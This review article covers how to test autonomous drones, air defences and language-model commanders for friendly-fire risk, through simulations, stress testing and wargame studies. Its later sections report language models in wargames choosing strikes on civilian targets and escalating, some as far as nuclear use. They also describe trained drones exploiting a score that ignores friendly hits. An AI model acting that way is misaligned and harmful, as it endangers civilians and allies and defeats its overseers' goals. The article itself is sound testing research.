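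Munoz assumed that the ship would detect every attacker accurately and that targeting would be perfect. He added some error to the interceptors' estimates of an attacker's position, but none to its identity. The scenario contains no friendly aircraft apart from the interceptors. As he describes the model, an interceptor that explodes can destroy only the attacker that the ship assigned to it.

This matters most for his finding about the number of interceptors. If the ship mistakes a friendly helicopter for an attacker, one interceptor would destroy the helicopter 85 per cent of the time, and three would destroy it 99.7 per cent of the time. Sending three makes the defence much more reliable, but it also makes an identification error almost certainly fatal.

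Sending three interceptors at each attacker also leaves many armed drones without a target. If the interceptors arrive one after another, each attacker uses up an average of 1 + 0.15 + 0.15², or about 1.17, of its three. Against 100 attackers, about 183 interceptors would still be flying after their targets had gone. Munoz counted these as lost, and suggested that a later study let them switch to other attackers so that the ship could carry fewer. Each switch would require a new identification, made quickly in crowded airspace, and a model with perfect targeting would leave out any mistakes in these identifications.

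Munoz was surprised that blast range made little difference. He explains that a bigger explosion does not help an interceptor that cannot reach its target. A bigger explosion would also endanger neighbouring interceptors, but a new damage rule alone would not have enabled his model to show this. He describes each time step as one minute, in which a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 3 kilometres. It crosses the largest blast range he tested, 20 metres, in 0.4 seconds, so two interceptors could pass dangerously close between updates without the program registering it.

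Munoz checked that the program behaved as he intended, but did not validate it against real engagements.

### Fifty drones against fifty

*UAV Swarm Tactics* (Gaertner, 2013) describes a simulated battle between fifty Blue and fifty Red drones, all of the same type, in a space 10 kilometres square and 4 kilometres high. Each side tries to destroy the other's base by crashing drones into it, while shooting down drones that threaten its own base.

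No central controller directs the drones. At every step, each drone compares the distance to the enemy base with a cost for each enemy drone that its side has detected:

cost = (*m* + *f*) × (distance to the enemy drone + an allowance for turning towards it)

Here *m* is the number of teammates already assigned to that enemy, and *f* is a weight from 0 to 10 for how much priority the swarm gives attack over defence. The drone flies to the target with the lowest value. In Gaertner's example, *f* is 9, no teammate is assigned to the enemy drone, and it is 0.7 kilometres away and straight ahead, which gives it a value of 6.3 kilometres. If the enemy base is 6 kilometres away, the drone flies to the base instead.

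Gaertner varied twelve factors, including each side's weight, the number of drones that could chase one target, the number of hits a base could take and Blue's starting formation. He estimated that testing every combination of three values for each factor would take about two years of computing, so he chose 1,050 combinations that would show the factors' separate and combined effects. A small pilot experiment indicated that 126 repetitions of each combination would be enough, for a total of 132,300 battles.

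The weights had the most effect on who won. Once Red set its weight to 5 or more, Blue's chance of winning fell sharply, and Blue's own weight made little difference. Keeping the swarm close together in flight mattered less than Gaertner had expected. A statistical model fitted to the results predicted the winner in about 86 per cent of the battles he had set aside to test it.

Gaertner states that his detection procedure assumes perfect identification of friend and foe. When a drone has its target in range and nearly straight ahead, it fires, and the program calculates only the chance of hitting that target. He describes no check for teammates in the line of fire and no way for a stray shot to hit one. A drone with an assigned target also stops following the rule that keeps it apart from its teammates, so drones can bunch up while they are shooting.

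He found that a defensive swarm did better when more of its drones could chase the same enemy, up to a limit of nine. Nine drones around one target make 9 × 8, or 72, pairings of a shooter with a teammate it might hit, while three drones make only six. If every pairing carried the same small risk, the larger group would face 12 times the risk of friendly fire. Sending more drones after each target might still be better overall, but simulations with no risk of friendly fire can't show whether it would be.

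The scoring would also hide friendly losses. A battle ends as soon as one base is destroyed, which Gaertner calls the biggest weakness of his scenario. Blue lost more drones in the configurations where it won most often. If the model had allowed friendly fire, a swarm that shot down several of its own drones would still have won by destroying the enemy base.

### The same fight as a Markov model

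Gaertner also described the battle with a Markov model, which moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. He began with one drone on each side. While the drones are unengaged, each has a 0.49 chance of getting behind the other and a 0.01 chance of destroying the enemy base. A pursuer then shoots down its opponent with probability 0.60, loses it with probability 0.28, or ends up being pursued itself with probability 0.10. The remaining 0.02 is the probability that one of the two bases is destroyed.

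Following these moves to the end gives each drone a 0.47 chance of shooting down the other and a 0.03 chance of destroying the enemy base. Gaertner used these four probabilities for each event in a battle of 50 drones against 50, subtracting one drone after each shootdown. A base almost always falls before either swarm is wiped out, because wiping out a swarm takes at least 50 shootdowns and the chance that both bases survive 50 events is about 4.5 per cent (0.94⁵⁰).

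In this model, the chance that the next event destroys a base does not depend on how many drones are left. Suppose ten Blue drones shot each other down before the battle began. Blue would start with 40 drones against 50, but its chance of winning would fall only from 50 per cent to about 49.7 per cent. An analyst could add friendly fire to the model and conclude that it hardly matters, but the model's structure guarantees that result.

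Gaertner chose the transition probabilities himself because there were no measurements to use. He was somewhat reassured that the results of the Markov and agent-based models agreed in direction. This is reasonable for the value of attacking early, but the agreement gives no reassurance about friendly fire, because he left misidentification out of both models and ended both battles when the first base was destroyed.

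### A tabletop game and a Marine company

People in a simulated battle can use tactics that no programmer has written down. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game for RAND. Players fought company-sized battles between US and Russian forces, once in a baseline version and once with vehicles that used artificial intelligence. The rules covered remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, and allowed countermeasures such as jamming.

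The remotely operated vehicles had clear disadvantages compared with both autonomous and crewed ones, which opponents found easy to exploit. Players used the robotic vehicles for armed reconnaissance, often explicitly as bait. As players discussed the vehicles' capabilities and limits, they changed how they used them.

RAND's summary lists no finding about friendly fire or mistaken identity, and two games would be weak evidence anyway. But the use of robots as bait deserves attention in a friendly-fire study because it draws fire by sending friendly vehicles out in front, where gunners expect to see only enemies. A simulation that kept all friendly vehicles behind a front line would never produce that situation.

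Drone swarms have also become less hypothetical since Munoz and Gaertner wrote. Gulosh (2018) notes in *Employment of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Drone Swarms* that the Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 autonomous drones at once in August 2015. Testers can therefore measure some things the earlier studies had to assume, such as how reliably drones in a swarm communicate.

Gulosh simulated 30,000 missions in which a Marine infantry company cleared an area held by a capable enemy. The company's fire-support team engaged, on average, twice as many enemy fighters with reconnaissance swarms as with the single drone that a company then had. One type of swarm reduced US casualties by up to half. Gulosh warns that the programs cannot be considered validated.

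If engaging twice as many fighters takes twice as many fire missions, the team has twice as many chances to shell the wrong people. Friendly-fire incidents would then rise unless the swarm's better view at least halved the chance of error in each mission. The team's total casualties could still fall because it would have killed more of the enemy, so a study needs to count friendly-fire casualties separately.

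### Turning orders into conditions a program can check

Gaertner's weight is a very simple order expressed as a number. When it is set to 10, the swarm presses on to the base and mostly ignores enemy drones. Rules of engagement take more work to encode because, for each part of a rule, the programmer has to decide which data to use, what threshold to apply and what to do if the data are missing.

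For example, an officer might order a battery to fire on hostile aircraft that threaten a depot. A programmer could turn this into four conditions, all of which must hold before the battery fires:

- The aircraft's current label is "hostile".
- It is within 10 kilometres of the depot.
- It is getting closer to the depot.
- No known friendly aircraft is within 500 metres of the interceptor's planned path.

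A computer can check each of these conditions every second, but the first depends on how the software handles an aircraft it cannot identify. The rules "fire if hostile" and "fire unless friendly" give the same result when every aircraft is known to be one or the other. Suppose, however, that a battery is tracking 100 aircraft and has labelled 60 friendly, 10 hostile and 30 unknown. The first rule makes 10 of them possible targets and the second makes 40. A simulation with perfect identification, such as Munoz's or Gaertner's, has no unknowns, so a tester could not tell from the results which rule the programmer had written.

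Airspace plans are easier to translate because they are already mostly numbers. Each entry becomes a block of space with a floor, a ceiling, opening and closing times, and a list of permitted users. An aircraft is inside a corridor if it is close enough to the centre line and at a permitted height while the corridor is open. Two entries conflict only if they overlap on the map, in height and in time.

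A plan might open a drone corridor from 14:00 to 14:30 at heights of 500 to 700 metres, and schedule artillery shells to cross it at 600 metres at 14:40. The plan contains no conflict, because the two uses are ten minutes apart. But if a headwind delays a drone and it is still in the corridor at 14:40, the shells could hit it. Testers therefore need to check the plan for internal conflicts before the simulated battle starts, and check the aircraft's true positions while the battle runs.

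The violation checker should be separate from the software it checks. If both use the same faulty translation of a rule, the battery will break the officer's order and the checker will report that it complied. The checker also needs every unit's true identity and position, which the battery must not have. Ideally, a second team would write the checker from the original orders, without looking at the first team's code.

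### Two sound rules and one friendly shot

Translations can conflict even when each one is correct. In an invented example, a friendly drone flies south along a corridor 2 kilometres wide. Its transponder is off so that the enemy cannot track the signal, and friendly units recognise it by its position in the corridor. A friendly battery guards a depot 12 kilometres east of the corridor's centre line.

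The drone's rule is to fly directly away from any enemy missile launcher it detects within 10 kilometres until it is 15 kilometres away, and then return to its route. The battery's rule is to fire on an unidentified aircraft if it is within 10 kilometres of the depot and has flown towards it for 30 seconds outside any corridor.

Both rules are sensible. In a test without the battery, the drone escapes the launcher and gets home. In a test without the launcher, the battery ignores friendly drones in the corridor and shoots down intruders. Now suppose that an enemy launcher switches on its radar 10 kilometres west of the drone. The drone turns east at 60 metres a second, straight towards the depot. Ignoring the time it takes to turn, the encounter goes like this:

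| Time | Drone's distance from centre line | Distance from depot | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 km | 12 km | The drone detects the launcher and turns east |
| 17 s | 1 km | 11 km | It leaves the corridor |
| 47 s | 2.8 km | 9.2 km | It has flown towards the depot for 30 seconds outside the corridor, so the battery fires |
| 83 s | 5 km | 7 km | It would have been safe from the launcher and turned back |

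No equipment failed, nobody jammed a signal and both machines obeyed their orders. The shot also depended on the position of the enemy launcher. The drone would have fled south within the corridor if the launcher had been to the north, and west, away from the depot, if it had been to the east. Testers who tried only those two positions would have judged the pair safe.

An analyst could find this clash on paper. The drone's rule lets it go up to 5 kilometres from the centre line, but the battery's rule allows it to fire on a drone that has gone 2.8 kilometres towards the depot, so the rules conflict between those distances. Checking by hand becomes impractical as the number of rules grows. Twenty rules make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each may clash only at certain speeds, positions and delays. Simulation can cover many more of these cases, although the rarest need special search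 methods.

Each repair adds a risk. If the battery waited 90 seconds instead of 30, the friendly drone would turn back in time, but an enemy drone flying at the same speed would get 3.6 kilometres closer before the battery could fire. If the friendly drone switched on its transponder whenever it left the corridor, the battery could recognise it, but so might the enemy launcher it was escaping from. If the drone had to stay in the corridor, it would be safe from the battery but more exposed to the launcher. Testers can run all three repairs against the same set of attacks and compare the damage to the depot and the friendly losses caused by each side's fire.

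### What separation costs

Commanders can also avoid such meetings by keeping different kinds of aircraft apart, but this takes time. Suppose 12 crewed jets and 12 drones have to return through one corridor at a rate of one aircraft a minute. If they can mix freely, the return takes 24 minutes. If the corridor must stay empty for five minutes whenever the type of aircraft changes, the return takes 29 minutes when all the jets come first. It takes 49 minutes when jets and drones alternate in groups of four, because the type changes five times.

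The delay can create new dangers. Aircraft at the back of the queue burn fuel while they wait, and some may have to leave the planned route to land elsewhere. If nearby batteries have to hold their fire while the corridor is in use, they now do so for twice as long. A commander under missile attack might well close the corridor early, with friendly aircraft still in it. To capture these dangers, a simulation of the separation rule should include the queue, fuel use and the orders that a commander might change under pressure.

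### When the drones learn their own rules

Munoz and Gaertner wrote their drones' rules by hand. Developers can instead have software learn to fight by playing many simulated battles and adjusting its behaviour to raise its score. Leaving friendly fire out of the simulation then does more harm, because it affects how the drones behave as well as what the testers see. If shots pass harmlessly through teammates, firing through them doesn't lower a drone's score, and it may bring down an enemy sooner. Training would reward this behaviour, and the drone would keep doing it after deployment.

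The simulation must allow friendly hits and subtract enough points for them. Suppose a shot has a 60 per cent chance of destroying an enemy and a 10 per cent chance of destroying a teammate. If the drone gains one point for an enemy and loses one for a teammate, the shot is worth 0.5 points on average, so the drone learns to take it. If it loses ten points for a teammate, the shot is worth −0.4 points on average, and the drone learns to hold its fire.

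The labels also have to be wrong as often in training as they would be in war. Training with perfect identification does not teach a drone to treat a "hostile" label as possibly wrong, even when the labelled aircraft is flying home along a friendly route. Raising the penalty for hitting a friend would not fix this, because a drone that never encounters a mislabelled friend in training is never penalized for shooting at one.

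## Searching simulations for rare friendly-fire events

Testers who repeat a simulated battle with fresh random numbers will mostly see ordinary battles, because the combinations of faults that lead to friendly fire are rare. Let *p* be the probability that a run ends in friendly fire. In *N* independent runs, the expected number of incidents is *Np*, with a standard deviation of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the standard deviation by the expected number gives ε, the relative error in the testers' estimate of *p*. Solving for *N* then gives the number of runs they need:

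*N* = (1 − *p*)/(*p*ε²)

If the probability of a friendly-fire incident in a run, *p*, is 1 in 100,000 and the testers want a relative standard error of 10 per cent, the number of runs they need, *N*, is 0.99999/(0.00001 × 0.01), or about ten million. At ten minutes a run, that would take 190 years on one processor, or ten weeks on a thousand. The runs would contain only about 100 incidents, and the estimate of *p* would still be more than 10 per cent off about a third of the time.

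Brute-force simulation works when each run is short. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports results for ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In one set of 5,956,128 simulated encounters, the chance of a near-collision was about 1.7 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 for the older system, TCAS. If the encounters were independent and equally weighted, the relative error in the ACAS X figure is about 3 per cent. But an encounter between two aircraft is over quickly, while a battle can last for hours and involve hundreds of machines.

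Testers will often see no incidents. If *p* is the chance of an incident in each run, the chance of seeing none in *N* runs is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper limit on *p* of about 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is about 1 in 1,000 per run. This is weak assurance, because a fault as rare as the illustrative Patriot error of one sortie in 20,000 has about an 86 per cent chance of never appearing in 3,000 random runs.

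The limit also applies only to the simulated world, and only if the runs are independent. For a common-cause error in a classifier, 3,000 runs over the same terrain in the same light are closer to one independent trial than to 3,000.

### Designed experiments

Testers can make better use of their runs by choosing the conditions deliberately, as Gaertner did for his drone battles. A common design, the Latin hypercube, divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. With 100 runs, jamming strength and every other factor each take 100 evenly spread values.

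Such designs are good at finding which factors matter on average, but they can easily miss a small set of conditions that leads to friendly fire. If friendly fire requires three factors each to lie in a particular tenth of their range, that set makes up 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, of the possible conditions. A thousand randomly scattered runs would miss it 37 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent of the time if friendly fire requires four such factors.

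Testers also have to know which variables to change. In *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance*, Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues (2015) write that designed experiments suit a trusted platform with a new engine or sensor. For an autonomous platform, the relevant variables are poorly defined and possibly unknown, because the platform acts on its own changing picture of the world, which depends partly on what other units do. They therefore want designed experiments to be only one part of a longer test process.

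### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers make the dangerous conditions common in the simulation and then correct the result for having done so. The estimate is:

*p* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *f*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the set of conditions in run *i*, and *I* is 1 if the run ended in friendly fire and 0 otherwise. Those conditions have probability *f* in the war being simulated and probability *q* in the testers' sampling. An incident therefore counts for less the more the testers raised the probability of its conditions.

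In the earlier Patriot illustration, friendly fire occurs when the transponder fails (1 sortie in 1,000) and the aircraft descends like a missile (1 in 20), so the true rate is 1 in 20,000. If the testers make each condition occur in half of the runs, a quarter of the runs end in friendly fire. Each incident has a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.05/0.5), or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is a quarter of 0.0002, or 1 in 20,000, which matches the true rate. The testers need about 300 runs for a relative error of 10 per cent, whereas ordinary random sampling would take about two million.

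The saving in runs depends on the testers knowing roughly which conditions are dangerous. If they make the transponder fail in 99.9 per cent of runs, they will hardly ever see an incident in which it works. When one does appear, it will have a weight of about 1,000 and throw the estimate far off. Lee and colleagues add that importance sampling finds rare events faster than plain random sampling but does not use the order of events. The same turn by an aircraft may be harmless at one moment and fatal ten seconds later.

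### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues designed adaptive stress testing to search through such sequences. At each time step, a learning program picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a change of course by another aircraft. The simulator moves forward one step and returns the probability of that disturbance. The program searches for the most likely sequence that ends in failure, which is the one with the highest product of these probabilities.

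The program learns from a score with three parts. A run that ends in failure earns a reward, and a run that ends safely loses points according to how far it was from failure. Each disturbance also adds the logarithm of its probability, which is more negative the less likely the disturbance is. If one route to a failure needs disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, the logarithms total about −5.3. A route needing disturbances with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 totals about −11.5, so the program favours the first, more likely route.

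The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a branching record of the disturbances tried so far. In each run, the program chooses branches by their past scores, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried. When it reaches the end of a branch, it adds a new disturbance, finishes the run with random disturbances, and updates the scores of the branches it used.

The Federal Aviation Administration supplied prototypes of ACAS X only as compiled programs, so the researchers could not see their internal state. Instead, they controlled the seeds that start the simulator's random-number generator. Reusing the same seeds reproduces the same encounter exactly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives another reason for using seeds: the simulator combines sensor, aircraft and pilot models and is too complicated to control piece by piece. The approach would suit a force that buys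 drones from several manufacturers who will not share their code.

The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found near-collisions in 18 of them, counting any approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Several happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In a separate comparison using equal computing time, plain random sampling found no near-collisions.

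The most relevant result for groups of military systems came from 100 encounters among three aircraft, 25 of which ended in a near-collision. ACAS X units send each other messages, pair by pair, to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they pass above and below it. In some of the encounters the search found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so all three got the same instruction and kept closing on one another. Tests with only two aircraft could not have shown this fault. The development team already knew about it, but the search found it without anyone describing it to the program.

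A variant of the method runs two versions of a system side by side and looks for cases in which one fails and the other does not. In 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 sequences in which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS avoided one, and 39 in which the reverse happened. Testers could use the same method on an air-defence update, to look for cases in which the new software shoots down a friendly aircraft and the old software does not. Such cases would be worth finding even if the update were safer overall.

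### Searching for boundaries

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, searches for places where a small change in the scenario produces a large change in the outcome. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a way to choose the few scenarios worth an expensive live test. Its example is an underwater vehicle that must pass three obstacles, reach a goal and return before its battery runs out. The scenario has six numbers to vary, which set the positions of the obstacles.

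Testers first define what can vary and how to score the result. RAPT runs an initial batch of scenarios and fits a statistical model that predicts the score of untried ones. It then picks new scenarios where the model predicts a sharp change in score or has little data nearby, runs them, and refits the model. After the last run, it groups the scenarios by outcome and pairs up close neighbours that ended differently. In one pair, moving an obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 on the map's scale was the difference between a collision and a safe return.

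Random variation between runs makes these boundaries harder to find. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, generated 40,000 scenarios with five varying inputs and ran each ten times. The vehicle could succeed completely in one run of a scenario and end up in a forbidden zone in the next, because its estimate of its position drifted and its route planning ignored that error. In tests on artificial functions with known boundaries, RAPT's search found the boundaries more efficiently than evenly spread runs when there was little noise, but lost this advantage when there was enough noise. At the highest drift rate in the vehicle simulation, RAPT labelled the whole test space a boundary.

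The researchers avoided this problem by replacing pass-or-fail scores with measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint. Boundaries based on measurements stayed in place even when drift made the vehicle miss its target every time. They were also more informative. The two cases in a pass-or-fail pair might differ only in whether the same route just touched a forbidden zone or just missed it, while a pair based on distances showed the vehicle deciding differently about when to turn back. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) reports that naval test facilities have used RAPT.

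These trials involved one vehicle at a time, but the method could work for groups if the varying inputs included other units' positions and timing. In the earlier example, the battery waits 20 seconds for an answer from the command software, so one boundary lies at a delay of 20 seconds. Jamming makes the delay vary, so a pass-or-fail score would be noisy near that boundary. Scoring each run by the number of seconds to spare would show the boundary more clearly.

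### Scenarios written by language models

All these methods search a space that somebody has already defined, and language models might help to define it. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoSimTest, a system in which a developer types a goal, such as testing a drone on a search-and-rescue mission. One language-model agent looks up similar cases among about 200 past drone incidents and writes a scenario, which a person checks. Other agents turn the scenario into files for the simulator and the drone, and later analyse the flight logs.

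AutoSimTest wrote 25 scenarios for five civilian uses. Two of its developers rated all 25 relevant and useful, and all the files passed automatic validity checks. The ratings measure whether the scenarios were sensible, not how many faults they exposed. Many of the scenarios were similar. For example, avoiding obstacles in a flood tests nearly the same thing as avoiding them in smoke. Newer language models would probably write more varied scenarios than the 14-billion-parameter model used here.

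The trials put a single drone through its mission, with hazards from weather, terrain, obstacles and failing sensors, so they could not have revealed two friendly drones endangering each other. DroneReqValidator, an earlier platform that does not use language models, can simulate several drones. *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how it varies the weather and other conditions within set ranges and checks whether the drones stay far enough apart. Computing power limits how many drones it can handle. *DroneReqValidator* (Zhang, Shivalingaiah and Agrawal, 2023) compares 5 drones with 20 on one desktop computer and reports that the main processor became the bottleneck at 20, because the software that controls and monitors the drones kept switching between them.

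Joining AutoSimTest and DroneReqValidator looks feasible, since AutoSimTest already writes files for AirSim, the simulator DroneReqValidator runs on. To generate friendly-fire scenarios, the agent would need records such as Dstl's catalogue instead of records of civilian drone accidents, along with the force's orders and airspace plan. Adaptive stress testing could then start from these scenarios and search for the disturbances that make each one go wrong.

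### Setting up a search for friendly fire

The search looks for runs in which a friendly weapon hits a friendly unit. That failure is easy to define, but it is harder to score how close the other runs came to it. The distance between an interceptor and a friendly drone is useless as a score because the battery never fires in most runs, and all of those runs would score the same. A better score follows the steps that lead to the shot. While the drone is inside its corridor, the score can be its distance from the edge. Once it has strayed and failed to answer an IFF query, the score can be the time left between the command software's answer and the battery's deadline. An answer after 18 seconds then counts as closer to failure than one after 5, so the search can try longer delays to get closer to a shootdown.

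The testers should also search for enemy missiles that get through. Otherwise, a battery that never fires would pass.

Testers must then decide what the search may change. If it can change anything, it will find cases where a friendly drone flies straight at the bridge that the battery guards and is shot down. This is friendly fire, but testers learn little from it. Some of the ACAS X failures were of this kind, with pilots manoeuvring hard against their instructions before obeying them. Lee and colleagues judged these failures very unlikely in practice.

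A friendly-fire search should distinguish rare natural events from an enemy's deliberate actions, as *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (2022) does. A single search program that controls both random failures and the enemy would make the drone's transponder break down at the exact moment the enemy attacks, even though a real enemy can choose when to attack but not when a transponder breaks.

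| What varies | Who or what controls it | Treatment in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder faults, navigation drift, ordinary message delays | Chance | Each has a probability, so unlikely sequences score worse |
| Errors in a shared classifier | The software and the scene | One draw for each kind of scene, applied to every drone that runs the software |
| Jamming, decoys and the timing of attacks | The enemy | Free choice within a fixed budget of equipment, with no penalty for being unlikely |
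| What the enemy knows | The enemy's sensors and past observations | The enemy sees only what its simulated sensors could detect |
| Routes and orders | Friendly commanders | Only the changes that the plan allows |

The testers search for the enemy plan *e* that maximises the probability of friendly fire, *P*(friendly fire | *e*), where the probability covers only random factors. Averaging over enemy plans would understate the risk. If the probability is 1 in 100,000 without jamming, 1 in 1,000 with constant jamming and 1 in 20 with jamming timed to the drones' return, the plain average is 1.7 per cent. But an enemy that has watched a few raids will time its jamming, so the force will face a probability of 5 per cent.

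The simulated adversary also has to react during the run. Scheidt and colleagues argue that testers cannot understand the effect of an autonomous system's actions without examining how adversaries respond to them. In their test system, each simulated unit makes its own decisions, using beliefs it forms from sensor data and messages. In *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT*, Bak, Betz and colleagues (2021) tested racing software by changing how the other cars behaved. Every planner they tested crashed while overtaking, and a focused search found several times more crashes than random changes did. Racing cars have simpler aims than an enemy commander, but the same technique could search for decoy flight paths or jammer timings that lead to friendly fire.

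### From a list of failures to a rate

A search program is designed to cause failures, so the share of searches that find one is higher than the system's failure rate. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18 per cent of their two-aircraft searches. That is about a thousand times the rate for a later version of ACAS X, which had near-collisions in about 0.017 per cent of simulated encounters from the same traffic model. More computing time would raise the search figure further, even though the aircraft would be no less safe. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove safety either, since the failure may occur in cases the program did not test.

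Scores for individual sequences do not solve this. The published ACAS X sequences have probability densities from about 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴, but a density is a probability per unit of each disturbance, so measuring in metres instead of feet would change it. Even if the scores were probabilities, the most likely sequence may account for little of the total risk. For example, 10,000 different sequences with a chance of 1 in 100 million each have a combined chance of 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times that of a single sequence with a chance of 1 in a million.

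Boundary searches can't be used to estimate how often failures will occur unless somebody assigns probabilities to the scenarios. In the underwater trials, Mullins and colleagues deliberately made the survey areas small and gave the vehicle barely enough fuel, so its failure rate partly reflects how hard they made the test.

Testers can estimate the rate of friendly fire by combining search with importance sampling. They first search for failures, then draw most of their runs from conditions close to those failures and reweight the results to correct for the oversampling. Keeping a tenth of the runs as ordinary random draws guards against failures the search missed. Every set of conditions is then at least a tenth as likely to be drawn as it would be in ordinary random sampling, so no incident can have a weight above 10.

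The testers still need *f*, the probability of each condition in war. In the two-aircraft ACAS X trials, it came from a traffic model built on a large body of radar data for US airspace. There is no comparable record of transponder failures and jamming for a future war. Reweighting helps because the testers can change *f* afterwards without rerunning the simulation. In the transponder example, if failures turn out to affect 1 sortie in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same 300 runs give a new rate of 1 in 2,000.

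## Language models as commanders in simulated operations

The drones and batteries in the earlier examples follow fixed rules or behaviour learned in training. Some developers now put a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, in charge of such machines. The model can read an order in ordinary words, write a plan and issue its own orders. Programmers no longer have to turn every order into conditions that a computer can check, but testers have to find out how the model interprets the orders it receives.

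Scout AI, a US start-up, tried this with real vehicles in a closed test in central California that became public in 2026. As Jacobs describes in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, someone entered a command phrase into the company's Fury Orchestrator software, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission. It gave tasks to models about a tenth of its size on a ground vehicle and several drones, and these models directed the driving and flying software. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck.

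Jacobs writes that no human intervened in real time. Scout AI says in its press release that Fury submits its plan to the commander for approval before acting. If both are true, the commander approved the strike before the drone found the truck. The company also says that Fury enforces limits on timing and authority across the fleet, and its chief technology officer says the software is designed to work under defined rules of engagement. Its chief executive expects the system to need at least another year of development before it is ready to deploy. In Jacobs's account, the truck is the only possible target, so the trial shows that a chain of models can complete a strike, but not that it would spare a friendly truck nearby.

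Fury gives each vehicle its orders in natural language, which adds a possible source of friendly fire. A condition such as "ignore the convoy from the north" could be lost whenever the order is reworded on its way to the drone. If each rewording had a 1 per cent chance of dropping the condition, three rewordings would lose it in about 3 per cent of missions. The drone would then attack the convoy while correctly following the instructions it received.

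### Six countries and thirty actions

Most tests of language models as commanders take place in wargames, without vehicles. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied which targets the models choose, adapting the design and code that Rivera and colleagues (2024) had used to study escalation. All five models in the 2024 experiment escalated, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons, according to a brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research. Escalation is still a common subject of such games, including those in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which put newer models in simulated nuclear crises.

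Drinkall's scenario begins just after a country called Oceana launches a surprise air and missile attack on its neighbour Eastland. The other four countries are a distant power with ties to Eastland, two regional allies and a mediator. One language model plays all six. On each of 14 simulated days, every country simultaneously chooses up to three actions from a fixed list and can send any number of messages. A "world model", which is also a language model, then summarises the consequences for them to read before the next day.

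The list has 30 actions, 15 of which are strikes. Five are against military targets such as an airbase, five against "dual-use" targets such as a bridge that both soldiers and civilians need, and five against civilian targets such as a hospital. The other actions range from peace talks to sanctions and naval deployments. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 30 times each. Ten of each model's runs were set in the South China Sea, ten in eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, with the scenario otherwise unchanged.

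The study counted strikes on civilian targets, which conflict with international humanitarian law, and strikes on dual-use targets, which may be lawful but need careful justification. It also assigned each kind of target an expected number of civilian deaths per strike, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, and calculated the average and highest values in each run. These are rough estimates, each the mean death toll of three especially deadly attacks from the previous decade. The hospital figure of 210, for example, comes from attacks that killed 60, 100 and 471 people. The study also gives two different values for a refugee camp, 86 and 64.

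| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any civilian strike | 67 per cent | about a third | 17 per cent |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Days 1–4 with a civilian strike | 7 per cent | 1 per cent | 0 |
| Days 10–14 with a civilian strike | 47 per cent | 16 per cent | 13 per cent |

Llama and Gemini were the only pair of models with a statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes, and no pair differed reliably in dual-use strikes. All three models became more dangerous as the war went on. The average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall would have found no civilian strikes by Gemini if he had stopped after day four.

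Six countries with three actions a day can take 252 actions in a run, so even Llama's strikes on civilians made up only about 1.4 per cent of the possible total. A program choosing at random among the 29 actions other than messages would have made about 43 such strikes per run, so the models were clearly avoiding them, though not reliably. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and that he needed more runs and more variations of the prompt. He also had no human players for comparison, and he does not claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave.

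### No mistaken identity

Each action in the simulation names the country that takes it and the country that receives it, so a country could apparently bomb its own ally. Drinkall does not measure this. Such a strike would be a betrayal rather than friendly fire, because the models were always told what they were attacking. For example, the list of actions described the strike on a refugee camp as an attack on a settlement of displaced people that would cause extensive civilian harm. Drinkall says he did not simulate uncertain information, despite the study's title. The countries also have no individual units that could stray into one another's path.

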